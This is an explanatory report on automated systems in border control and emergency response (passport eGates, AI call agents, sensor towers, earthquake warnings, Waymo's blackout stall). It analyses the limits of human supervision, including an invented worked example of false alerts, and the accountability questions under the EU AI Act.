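# Autonomous AI and robots in border control and emergency response under minimal human supervision: failures, accountability and oversight

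## What is automated at borders and in emergencies, and what people still do

Border agencies and emergency services are handing more of their daily work to software and machines. Gates compare travellers' faces with their passports, programs sort visa applications, towers scan open country for people on foot, voice software answers telephone lines, and warning systems send earthquake alerts to phones. Most of these systems carry out one step in a longer process and leave an official in charge of the rest. They don't usually have full autonomy over who may enter a country or where an ambulance goes. The systems vary greatly in how much of their work the official can see and how long he or she has to step in.

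### A traveller at a passport gate

An Australian tourist lands at London Stansted and joins the queue for the ePassport gates, or eGates, which the United Kingdom has used since 2008. A "roving" officer from Border Force, the agency that staffs the UK border, watches the queue for children at risk and anyone else who needs a closer look. At the gate, the tourist puts her passport on a reader, a camera takes her picture, and software compares it with the photograph in the passport's chip. Comparing one face with one claimed identity is called verification, or 1:1 matching. The system also checks her details against government records, including a watchlist of people and documents that trigger extra checks, refusal or detention.

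If every check passes, the doors open and she has permission to enter the country. The Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Immigration (Leave to Enter and Remain) (Amendment) Order* (2026) says that an eligible person gets this permission by passing through the gate, so no officer approves it beforehand. A monitoring officer who watches the gates on a screen and can intervene is "on the loop". An officer who had to press a button before each door opened would be "in the loop". At Luton airport, up to two officers watch 15 gates, according to *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024), the UK chief inspector of borders' report on visits to three airports in May 2023. With that many gates to watch, they can give each passenger only a few seconds of attention.

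When a check fails, the doors stay shut and the system sends the tourist to a referrals officer, who sees a code for the reason and questions her. This handover from the system to a person is called escalation. The gate can admit her or refer her, but only an officer can refuse her entry. The government's guidance page *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, updated in November 2026, lists common causes of failed checks, including a damaged chip, a missing digital permit, a hat, and a face that has changed since the passport photograph. If the software fails to recognise the right person, as in the last case, the error is called a false non-match. A false match links two different people, as when a gate admits someone who carries a cousin's passport. The page also warns that Border Force may not always explain in detail why a gate turned someone away.

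Some gates now work without a passport. The *Guide to faster travel through the UK border* describes "contactless travel" for eligible passengers at participating airports. British passport holders got it at East Midlands Airport on 6 October 2026, and all major UK airports should have it by early 2027, according to the law firm Withers in *AI, Immigration And The Data-Driven Border State* (2026). When there is no document to compare a face against, software normally has to search for that face among many stored ones, such as those in the European Union's Entry/Exit System, a register of visitors from outside the Union. This is called identification, or 1:N matching.

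### A caller on an automated line

In March 2026 the sheriff's office in San Diego County, California, began using voice software to answer its non-emergency telephone line. Figueroa (2026), in *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*, describes how it handles a call about a car break-in. The software answers at once, asks what happened, asks follow-up questions if needed, and routes the call, sometimes to another police force. If it cannot determine how to handle the call, it places the caller in a queue for a dispatcher. Callers can also ask for a dispatcher, but they join the same queue, where the average wait was 128 seconds on one day soon after the launch. Dispatchers still answer every call to 911, the US emergency number.

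So the software decides what sort of help the caller wants, and the dispatcher hears only the calls it passes on. Software like this is an AI agent, meaning that it pursues a goal through several steps and chooses its actions without instructions for each one. It is a fairly simple agent, since its goal is to route a call. The sheriff's office is the deployer, the body that uses the system, and the company Hyper is the system's provider.

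Escalation rules matter a lot on a telephone line because callers may not know they exist. In *Have a non-emergency?* (Norcross, 2026), an assistant fire chief in Oregon explains the rules for a call agent named Ava. A caller who says "dispatcher" three times gets a person, and so does a caller with a gunshot in the background. Someone whispering because an intruder is downstairs may give neither signal. The fire chief says Ava can also detect anxiety in a voice and ask about it, but he gives no figures for how often it does. New Orleans goes further by letting software answer some 911 calls, but only when all operators are busy and the call comes from near a crash that someone has already reported, according to *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026).

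### Towers, rankings and warnings

An embodied system is a machine that senses and acts in the physical world, such as a sensor tower on the US–Mexico border, a drone or a patrol robot. A humanoid robot guiding travellers at a border post would also be one. *Trump's $46 billion 'smart wall' with Mexico bets on AI and scale* (Santana, 2026) describes newer towers that scan an area, analyse what the cameras pick up and alert Border Patrol agents to anything suspicious. An agent then decides whether to send a patrol. Under the US statute reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025), such a tower counts as "autonomous" only if it can detect, identify, classify and track things in real time and adjust its operation "without the active engagement of personnel or continuous human command or control". The section funds only towers that pass the government's test of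 these abilities.

Some immigration agencies use software to sort applications or rank people. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, describes one such tool in *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. The tool sorts visitors' applications to extend their stay into routine and complex. It approves the eligibility of the routine ones and sends the complex ones to an officer for a full review. An officer then checks every applicant's security and criminal background, makes the final decision and may overturn the tool's approval. The tools never refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* shows that some programmes automate more of the process. For the electronic travel authorisation, software gives final approval to some applicants with no officer involved. In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a ranking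 that can count against people. Its "Hurricane Score" estimates how likely a person under its management but outside detention is to abscond, and a higher score brings closer case management, as Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* explains.

Automatic public warnings leave people the least time to intervene. On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert, the US earthquake early warning system, sent phone users a false alert about a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), from the US Geological Survey (USGS), traces the alert to five seismometers, of which three had faulty communications, one had broken down and one picked up city noise. Staff were on watch, but according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025), they checked the data after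 the alert had gone out, so they could only withdraw it.

| System | What the machine decides | What the person does, and in what time | What an error costs the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity gates | Whether face, passport and records allow the doors to open | Watches several gates at once, with seconds per traveller; questions those whom the gate refers | Delay, questioning or brief detention; an impostor may travel on a stolen passport |
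| Case-ranking tools | Which files are routine, who handles them, and sometimes part or all of an approval | Usually reads the file and makes the final decision, often in minutes | Months of waiting, closer surveillance, or a refusal by an officer whom the ranking has influenced |
| Sensor towers and drones | Whether a moving shape is a person, an animal or a vehicle, and whether to raise an alert | Looks at the alert and decides whether to send a patrol; may never see what the system ignored | A needless stop; or no rescue for someone lost or injured |
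| Patrol robots | Where to move and what to report | Watches from a distance and sends a colleague if needed | A needless stop; or a plea for help that nobody hears |
| Call agents | What the caller wants and where the call goes | Takes the calls that the agent passes on | Late help, or none |
| Automatic public warnings | Whether sensor readings amount to a real event, and whom to warn | Checks the data, often after the warning has gone out | Fright or injury after a false alert; no time to take cover after a missed event |

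### Two opposite harms

The last column of the table contains two kinds of harm. A system may wrongly act against someone, or it may fail to detect or help someone, and reducing one kind of harm tends to increase the other.

Neal found a clear case of wrongful action at Luton and Stansted. Many passengers from the European Union hold settled status, which gives them the right to live in the UK and to use the gates. Some had applied more than once, and Home Office systems still held a record of an earlier, unsuccessful application. The gates matched these passengers' faces correctly but referred them to officers because of the outdated records. Officers then had to question them and often detain them briefly while making enquiries.

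Failures to detect are harder to see because nobody reports what a machine missed. The person missed may be a child travelling with a trafficker at a gate, or a smuggler or a migrant with heatstroke in the desert. The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol* quotes a policy analyst who says that remote towers and similar tools have helped Border Patrol carry out search and rescue.

Designers can often reduce one harm by accepting more of another. A looser threshold for face matching turns away fewer rightful travellers but admits more impostors. An earthquake system that waited for more seismometers to agree would raise fewer false alerts but give people less time to take cover. The harm from a false match also depends on what the software compares the face with. It lets an impostor in if the comparison is with the passport presented, and stops an innocent person if it is with a watchlist.

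### What is in use and what is on offer

Only some of the automation in border control and emergency response is long established. In 2023 Border Force ran 293 automated gates at 21 UK ports. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, has sorted visa files with machine-learned rules since 2018, according to its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*. Jefferson County in Colorado has used an AI assistant since December 2022, and it handles up to 40% of calls on administrative lines, according to a March 2025 fact sheet from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

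Other systems are at the trial stage. Ava ran on six non-emergency lines in Oregon in a test due to end in June 2026. Border towers are between trial and routine use. Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (March 2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) planned to upgrade 148 existing towers with AI that year and add 50 new ones. By July, according to Santana, the border agency was deploying another 95. The Washington Technology article also describes a tower that the contractor GDIT built at its own expense in the hope of winning the work, and GDIT's claims for it are a sales pitch. Aurelian, which supplies call agents, makes a similar sales pitch in TechRadar's *AI is coming to 911 dispatch centers*, claiming that its software handles about three-quarters of non-emergency calls where it operates. Hyper's own chief executive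 told Figueroa that only a tiny percentage of 911 centres in the United States and Canada use AI.

The 2025 DHS inventory of AI uses includes an autonomous underwater vehicle. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) notes that the systems in the inventory are at various levels of deployment, so an entry may describe something still in development.

### Why agencies automate

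Staff shortages come up most often. The San Diego sheriff had 17 openings among 115 dispatcher posts. At the end of fiscal 2024, agencies on the US–Canada border had filled only 77% of the openings for specialists who watch camera-tower feeds, according to Government Executive's *Amid immigration agent hiring surge, watchdog flags shortages on the U.S.-Canada border* (2026).

Volume and speed are also major reasons to automate. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of ePassport gates* found that UK gates had processed more than 260 million passengers by July 2020, faster and with fewer staff than desks would need. The Oregon centre takes about 500,000 calls a year and had left non-emergency callers on hold for up to 25 minutes. An earthquake warning that waited for a person's approval could arrive after the shaking. Terrain is another reason. The US government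 plans to use sensors and towers along roughly 535 miles of its border with Mexico where the ground is too rugged for a wall.

At the border, though, the agencies caused part of the staff shortage themselves. Washington Technology cites several government audits which found that DHS staffing had not kept up with the growth in cameras and sensors. Each camera that someone has to watch adds to the shortage, and in 2022 the border agency concluded that it should prefer autonomous systems because they need fewer people to monitor them. In planning documents from January 2024, which The Markup obtained, officials hoped that operators "would need only to periodically monitor the system for accountability and compliance". This is close to minimal supervision, in which a person looks at the system for minutes or a few hours a day and most of its actions take effect without prior approval. At the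 time, one of the agency's 12 surveillance components was autonomous. UK gates also take most actions without prior approval, but an officer is supposed to watch them whenever they are open.

### Formal and effective control

A person has formal control over a machine when the rules allow them to make the final decision or stop the machine. That control is effective when they also have the time, information and means to notice a mistake and change the result. Agencies tend to report formal control. In its late 2024 inventory, DHS classed a border system that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles as having no impact on rights, because an agent reviews its output before making a decision. Just Security objects that the tool's whole purpose is to start a chain of events that ends with agents detaining people. The objection seems right, and reviewing alerts also doesn't cover what the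 system failed to flag.

Neal's inspection best shows how formal supervision can weaken over a working day. Border Force guidance recommends 30 minutes at the monitoring screen and sets a limit of one hour. Inspectors watched officers at Stansted do an hour and 45 minutes, and one at Luton had done almost two hours. The guidance also recommends at least two roving officers for more than ten gates. Stansted had 30 gates open and one roving officer, and managers there confirmed that the gates sometimes ran with none. These were short visits to three airports, and practice may have changed since. Supervision still had some value. When the exit doors of one gate stuck open, a monitoring officer noticed immediately, left the desk and intercepted the passenger.

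The same problem arises when officers process visa applications. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* quotes an immigration lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, who points to internal IRCC figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. That may be enough for an easy approval, but she worries about applications that a tool has marked as high-risk. There she expects automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to miss what it did not flag. Another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, says that applicants have no formal way to challenge the ranking. This is a gap in contestability, a person's practical ability to learn of a decision, obtain reasons, correct the data and have the result changed. The department replied that its tools operate under human oversight and do not make or alter decisions,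 which seems to conflict with its own list of tools that approve eligibility automatically.

The Home Office order of 2026 lowers the minimum age for using an automated UK gate from ten to eight, which the department expects to make another 1.5 million children eligible within a year. In its memorandum, the department accepts that there is a safeguarding risk when children encounter officers less often, and it relies on officers in the arrivals hall and at the monitoring screens to contain that risk.

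## How much a short daily check can catch: the theory of supervision

The theory of supervision comes mostly from industrial plants, cockpits and robotics laboratories. It gives rough estimates of how many machines one person can supervise and how much can go wrong between checks. Both matter for a border post where an official reviews the system for an hour a day.

### The ironies of automation

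Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a plant can make the human operator's job harder. Designers often regard operators as unreliable, so they automate as much as they can and leave operators the tasks they couldn't automate. These tend to be the rare and difficult cases, which operators learn to handle by running the plant every day. Manual skills fade without use, and knowledge is harder to recall when it is seldom used. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may therefore be out of practice when it fails.

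To take over, a person also needs to know what is happening at that moment. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone responding to an alarm does not have that time and must act on very little information.

Watching for faults is no easier. A company installs a machine because it does the job better than a person, and then has a person check the machine's work. The operator can't verify each decision at the machine's speed, so can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Attention to a quiet screen also lapses after about half an hour, which is also the time Border Force recommends for a stint at the eGate monitoring screen. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

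The argument carries over fairly well to passport gates. The officer who takes referrals sees the damaged chips and changed faces, but no longer sees the thousands of ordinary travellers from whom she would learn what a good match looks like. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have. She proposed giving operators hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or simulator practice if that was impractical. A border agency can provide hands-on practice by rotating staff between gates and desks. She also concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. Her paper doesn't measure how fast skills fade, so an agency can't use it to work out how much practice is enough.

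### How many machines one person can supervise

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) try to quantify the supervision of robots with two measures. Neglect time is how long a robot can be expected to run unattended before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long a person can expect to spend bringing it back to peak performance.

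Suppose that a patrol robot runs acceptably for 30 minutes on its own and then needs two minutes of attention. The supervisor deals with the first robot and leaves it. She has 30 minutes before it needs her again, and in that time she can deal with 30 ÷ 2 = 15 others. Counting the first robot, she can manage 16:

**maximum number of machines = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

With a seventeenth robot, the supervisor would take 32 minutes to attend to the other sixteen, so each robot would spend two minutes of every round below the threshold. In a mixed team, the supervisor likewise has to attend to all the other machines within each machine's neglect time, so a single drone that can run alone for only ten minutes would cut the team to six.

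The result is a generous upper bound, because it assumes that the machines are identical and independent and that the supervisor never rests. Sixteen robots would keep her busy every minute of the shift, but several studies have found that operators do markedly worse once they are busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping to 70% would limit her to 11 robots. Crandall and colleagues also point out that neglect time shrinks when the supervisor sets a higher standard or the surroundings become more complex. A supplier's claim that one person can run 16 robots therefore means little unless the supplier also states the standard and conditions it assumes.

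The formula also leaves out waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that a machine spends waiting for the supervisor:

**maximum number of machines = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

If each robot waits three minutes on average, the bound falls from 16 to 30 ÷ 5 + 1 = 7. A robot may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of delay in an experiment in which 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones. Waits averaged 35 seconds when the supervisor was busy with another drone and 264 seconds when she hadn't noticed the problem. Including these waits lowered the bound by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that supported the supervisor.

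The 36% drop came from the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Putting a person on the loop in this way shortened the delays but didn't remove them. Another version recommended ways to smooth out the busy periods, and operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Each version had only three operators, so the percentages are rough. The finding that unnoticed problems cause most of the delay is more useful for a border agency, because hiring more staff shortens a queue but doesn't by itself make anyone notice a fault.

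Later work disagrees about whether the original bound is too high. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common models both overestimate how many robots a person can manage. They explain that supervisors act on their own estimate of how long a robot can run alone, which may be wrong. In contrast, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the largest workable team always equals or exceeds the bound once neglect and interaction times vary and software schedules the supervisor's attention well. That result comes from mathematics and simulation, so it shows what good scheduling could achieve, while the study by Perkins and colleagues is closer to what people do.

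### When many machines need help at once

All these formulas use averages and assume that requests for help are spread out over time. If all 16 robots need attention at the same moment, the last one waits 30 minutes and the average wait is 15. An emergency also changes the averages. If smoke or a power cut reduced neglect time from 30 minutes to four and raised interaction time from two minutes to four, the bound would fall from 16 machines to two.

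Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported after a public hearing that over 1,500 of the taxis had stalled. At least three directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

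The taxis weren't independent of one another either. According to an analysis from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. Remote assistance that handles each car separately is poorly suited to freeing them in the right order.

Waymo's staffing probably looked ample on an ordinary day. The company's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote workers on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. The workers answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously. By the simple bound, one person can serve 43 cars if each car runs alone for at least 42 times as long as a request takes to handle. Outsiders can't check whether Waymo's cars do. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies the senator questioned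 refused to disclose how often their remote workers step in.

A dispatch centre that relies on call agents could face the same problem after an earthquake. More people call, the software passes on a larger share of the calls because they are unusual, and each of these takes a dispatcher longer. An average from quiet weeks is a poor guide to how many dispatchers the centre would need then.

### An invented border post: 100 alerts and one hour

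In this invented example, a border post handles 20,000 travellers a day, evenly spread around the clock. Software compares each traveller with a watchlist, raises an alert when it finds a likely match, and logs the alert. One officer reviews the log for an hour each day. One traveller in 50,000 is a true target. The software detects 95% of targets and raises a false alert for 0.5% of other travellers.

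On an average day, 20,000 ÷ 50,000 = 0.4 true targets reach the post, and the software detects 0.38 of them. It also raises 0.5% × 20,000 = 100 false alerts. About 99.6% of alerts are therefore false, and the officer would be right that often if she dismissed them all unread. If she reviews them in an hour, she has about 36 seconds for each. She will see a true alert once every two and a half days or so, after dismissing more than 250 false ones.

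This follows from the base rate, the share of travellers who are true targets. Fewer than one traveller a day is a true target, so the 0.5% false-alert rate applies to nearly all of the 20,000 and produces about 100 false alerts a day. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would barely change the officer's work, but cutting the false-alert rate to 0.05% would leave her about ten alerts a day and six minutes for each.

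Real systems can have a better ratio and still be wrong about most of the people they flag. The European Union screens air passengers by running software over their booking data. According to the European Commission's own impact assessment, five out of six people the software flagged were false matches. EDRi, a digital rights group that campaigns against the screening, reports the figure in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*. The EU's highest court allowed the automated analysis to continue with manual review, and how many false matches that review catches depends heavily on how much time the reviewers have.

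At the invented post, 36 seconds may not be enough to check an alert properly. If a proper check takes two minutes, the officer can do 30 a day. If she picks alerts at random, the chance that a true target triggers an alert and gets a proper check is about 28%. Suppose a manager, worried about missed targets, makes the software more sensitive. Detection rises to 99%, but false alerts double to 200. The officer still has time for only 30 checks, so the more sensitive software reduces the chance of catching a true target to about 15%.

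*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same point about software agents that write and run code. It treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues that asking a person to approve more actions can make a system less safe, partly because tired reviewers start to approve everything. A related paper, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any visible failure. The remedy is to send people fewer, better-chosen cases, but that only works if the software can tell which cases are worth reviewing.

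A daily review also comes an average of 12 hours after a true target has walked through the post. The post could instead hold everyone the software flags until the officer reviews them, but then about 100 innocent people a day would have to wait.

### How long a fault runs before anyone looks

Suppose the software develops a fault and handles 2% of travellers incorrectly, perhaps by refusing to open the gate for them. That is 400 people a day. The officer checks once a day, and the fault is equally likely to begin at any time between two checks, so on average it runs for 12 hours and affects about 200 people before she looks. If it begins just after a check, it affects nearly 400.

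Hourly checks cut the average delay to 30 minutes and the average number of people affected to about eight. They needn't take more staff time in total, since an hour a day can be split into 24 checks of two and a half minutes. But if engineers need three hours to repair the software after a check finds a fault, and the gates stay open meanwhile, another 50 people are affected. A faster repair, or a rule to close the gates as soon as a fault is found, would then help far more than checking every half hour.

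The officer may also miss the fault when checking. If each daily check has a one-in-four chance of revealing it, the fault lasts three and a half days on average and affects 1,400 people. Hourly checks with the same chance would reduce this to about 58. These figures assume that each check is independent of the others, which is often untrue. If the log contains no trace of the fault, checking it more often doesn't help, and after a month the fault has affected 12,000 people under either schedule.

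The outdated settled-status records at Luton and Stansted caused a fault of roughly this kind, because a log of the resulting referrals would look like one from a gate that was working correctly. Only someone who compared the records with the passengers' actual status could find the error. People don't reliably realise that they need such outside evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising AI coding agents ran tests but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect.

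*On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) sets out a procedure for choosing the interval between checks that gives the best overall result. A simple version works at the invented post for faults that do show up in the log. If a fault begins once every 50 days on average, then with daily checks the post wrongly treats 200 ÷ 50 = 4 people a day over the long run. If the agency also counts the burden of one check as equal to the harm to one such person, one check a day gives a total of 1 + 4 = 5 units, two checks give 2 + 2 = 4, and four checks give 4 + 1 = 5, so two is best. If the harm were four times as serious, the best number would be four, because the number of checks worth making grows only with the square root of the harm. The hard part is deciding how many checks equal the harm to one person, which can't be settled mathematically.

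### Which failures a daily check can see

How much a short daily check can catch depends largely on the kind of failure the officer is looking for. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a search for signals. The overseer must have access to the signals, notice them and interpret them correctly. The paper also separates real-time oversight, which can stop a single wrong output, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks. A daily check comes too late to protect the person affected by a wrong output and covers too short a period to show a trend.

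| Failure | What a daily check shows | What would catch it sooner or better |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden outage | The whole failure, though staff and travellers usually notice first | An automatic alarm and a safe way to stop |
| Gradual drift | A day much like the day before | Comparison over weeks or months |
| Wrong source data | Decisions that are consistent with the records | Comparison with outside evidence; complaints |
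| Silent omission | Nothing, because the log has no entry | Test cases with known answers; reports from outside |
| Correlated error across sites | A local fault, or nothing unusual | Central monitoring and an independent backup |
| Harm that is irreversible within minutes | The harm, after it has happened | Automatic safeguards, or a person in the loop |

A daily check can easily miss gradual drift. Suppose that false alerts at the invented post increase by 1% a day, starting from 100. Chance alone moves the daily count up or down by about ten, so an officer comparing one day with the next could not see the change. After 30 days the count reaches about 135, which is clearly higher than on the first day. To notice the rise, the officer would need a chart of the past month and a reason to look at it. Bainbridge described a harder case, in which automatic controls compensate for a developing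 fault and hide it until they can no longer do so. She concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

The officer never sees silent omissions. The software at the hypothetical post misses 5% of true targets, or one person every 50 days. Her 100 alerts contain no sign of that person, so spending more time on them would not help. The same is true when a call agent ends a call without passing it on.

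Correlated errors arise because many sites use the same software or data. If ten posts like the hypothetical post install the same faulty update, it harms about 2,000 people before the next daily check instead of 200. Comparing posts with each other is normally a good way to find a fault, but it does not reveal this one because they all make the same errors. If the fault makes the gates at all ten posts refer more people to officers, every officer needs help on the same day, as Waymo's remote workers did in the blackout.

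When harm becomes irreversible within minutes, the time of the next check hardly matters. By the time staff withdraw a false earthquake alert, people may already have run or fallen, and a caller whose heart has stopped can't wait for the evening review. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for AI agents whose actions are irreversible. Bainbridge went further, concluding that a plant that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the expense, and shouldn't be built if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

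## Who is answerable, and what an affected person may demand: legal and philosophical analysis

When a check comes too late to prevent the system's mistake, the person wronged needs someone to answer for it and a way to undo it. Philosophers have mostly asked who deserves the blame, while lawyers ask what the injured person may demand and from whom. These questions can have different answers, as a hypothetical case shows.

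### One refused traveller and three accounts of blame

A nurse from Peru lands at an airport in the European Union for her sister's wedding. She has a return ticket and a job to go back to. The border agency's software gives her a high risk score for overstaying because it has learned from past cases that people who book late and travel alone tend to overstay. No programmer told it to use that pattern. An officer with about two minutes for her case sees a red flag on his screen, asks her a few questions and refuses her entry.

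The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame for what they do. People are normally held responsible for a machine's behaviour if they could foresee and control it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets these conditions for its design, and the operator meets them for its use. Learning weakens both foresight and control, because the machine's behaviour comes from data rather than from rules that someone wrote. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

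The developer in the nurse's case never wrote a rule against late bookings, and the officer couldn't have known that the software had learned one. But the responsibility gap is narrower than it looks, because the developer could have measured how often the software flags honest travellers, even without foreseeing this particular refusal. The managers who bought it could have asked for that figure before giving officers two minutes per case. An airline that overbooks its flights is responsible for the passengers it leaves behind, even though it can't tell in advance who they will be. Matthias's argument is more convincing for a system that keeps learning in use, since last month's error rate may be a poor guide to today's.

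*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, examines who takes the blame in practice for accidents involving automated systems. Its cases include the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

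The officer fits this description fairly well. His name is on the refusal form, but he chose neither the software nor the two minutes. He had some control, since he could have asked to see the return ticket. Elish describes who tends to get blamed, but doesn't settle how much blame an operator deserves. Her account is a good reason to be wary when an agency defends a tool by pointing out that a human always makes the final decision, because the agency is also choosing in advance whom to blame.

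In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out a standard for avoiding both problems. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The tracing condition requires that its actions can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for it.

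The nurse's refusal fails the tracking condition because her return ticket and job, which are directly relevant to whether she would overstay, made no difference to the score. It probably fails the tracing condition too, because the officer doesn't understand the score and a manager who never asked about errors can't claim to understand the system. More staff wouldn't necessarily help, since a second officer with the same red flag and the same two minutes would fix neither failure. A passport gate that opens without prior approval could meet both conditions if it responds to the right facts and someone competent has accepted responsibility for how it works. However, both conditions are matters of degree, and the theory has no threshold that an inspector could apply.

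### Why the agency still has to answer

The nurse doesn't need to settle any of this before she complains. By law, the power to refuse entry belongs to a public authority. A court reviewing a refusal asks whether the authority used that power lawfully, and doesn't have to find a blameworthy employee. The authority doesn't transfer the power to a seller by buying software. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to the body that uses a system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites the Act's definition of a deployer, which includes a public authority "using an AI system under its authority".

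This is a good reply to the claim that automation leaves nobody answerable, but it mainly concerns legal status. It helps the nurse only if she learns that software played a part, obtains the reasons and reaches a court or complaints body in time, all of which depend on particular rules.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act sets its main duties for "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists high-risk uses. Point 7, on migration, asylum and border control, includes lie detectors, tools that assess the risk a person poses, tools that help examine applications, and systems that detect, recognise or identify people. *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a guide from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives examples of each. The nurse's score would count as high-risk because it evaluates a named person and steers her towards further checks. A surveillance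 tower whose alerts send out a patrol would also count.

The same equipment can fall inside or outside the rules depending on its purpose. A system that detects people at sea only to coordinate rescues is outside point 7, but becomes high-risk if its alerts also go to a border unit that acts on them. An agency can't avoid the rules by splitting a tool in two. If one module calculates overstay rates by route and another applies them to named travellers, the guide treats the combination as high-risk even though neither module would be on its own.

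Some tools within Annex III are exempt from the duties because they do only narrow or preparatory tasks, such as checking that a visa form is complete. The exemption does not cover sorting that affects the substance of a case. Canada's tool for visitor extensions would probably not qualify in the EU, because it approves the eligibility of some applicants.

Ordinary passport gates, the most familiar form of border automation, may be largely outside the high-risk rules. Point 1 of Annex III, on biometrics, excludes systems used only for 1:1 verification, and point 7 excludes checks of travel documents. The guide's border examples don't include an ordinary passport gate either.

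Point 5(d) of the Act covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch responders or set their priority (copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu). A voice agent on a non-emergency line is harder to classify, because its stated purpose is to handle routine calls but it still has to recognise a caller who has dialled the wrong number in an emergency. Point 5(d) doesn't mention public warnings, such as earthquake alerts.

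Under Recital 60 of the Act, states also must not use AI to get around the Refugee Convention or the principle of non-refoulement, which forbids returning people to places where they face persecution or serious harm. This limit applies however well a border system works. A recital guides how courts read a law but doesn't create a separate right, so a refused asylum seeker would rely on refugee law itself.

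### What human oversight means in the Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it, and stop the system safely. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reproduces the article in full. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act sets no minimum review time per case, but the oversight must suit the risks and the system's level of autonomy.

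Laux and Ruschemeier object that this division doesn't match the causes of automation bias. Providers must make overseers aware of the bias, but it also depends on working conditions that the deployer controls. In the nurse's case, the provider could comply with this part of Article 14 by adding a warning about over-reliance to the officer's screen, but it could do nothing about the two minutes. Proving that the bias affected a particular decision is also hard, because someone would have to establish what an unbiased decision would have been.

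Inspectors face a similar problem in judging whether human oversight works. Langer and colleagues contrast checklists, which might cover whether overseers have had training and whether a stop button exists, with experiments that test whether overseers catch errors. Checklists are cheap, but an arrangement can pass one without working. At Stansted, an inspector with a checklist would have found written limits on screen time, even though officers were exceeding them. Experiments would show more, but they cost more and their results may not apply at other sites. The best compromise is probably to run experiments on tools that could lead to someone being denied entry or emergency help, and use checklists for the rest.

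Bauer (2026), who heads a compliance firm, points out in the working paper *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 requires a person who is able to override the system, so having someone present isn't enough. An outsider can observe mostly procedure, such as a name on a rota or a training certificate.

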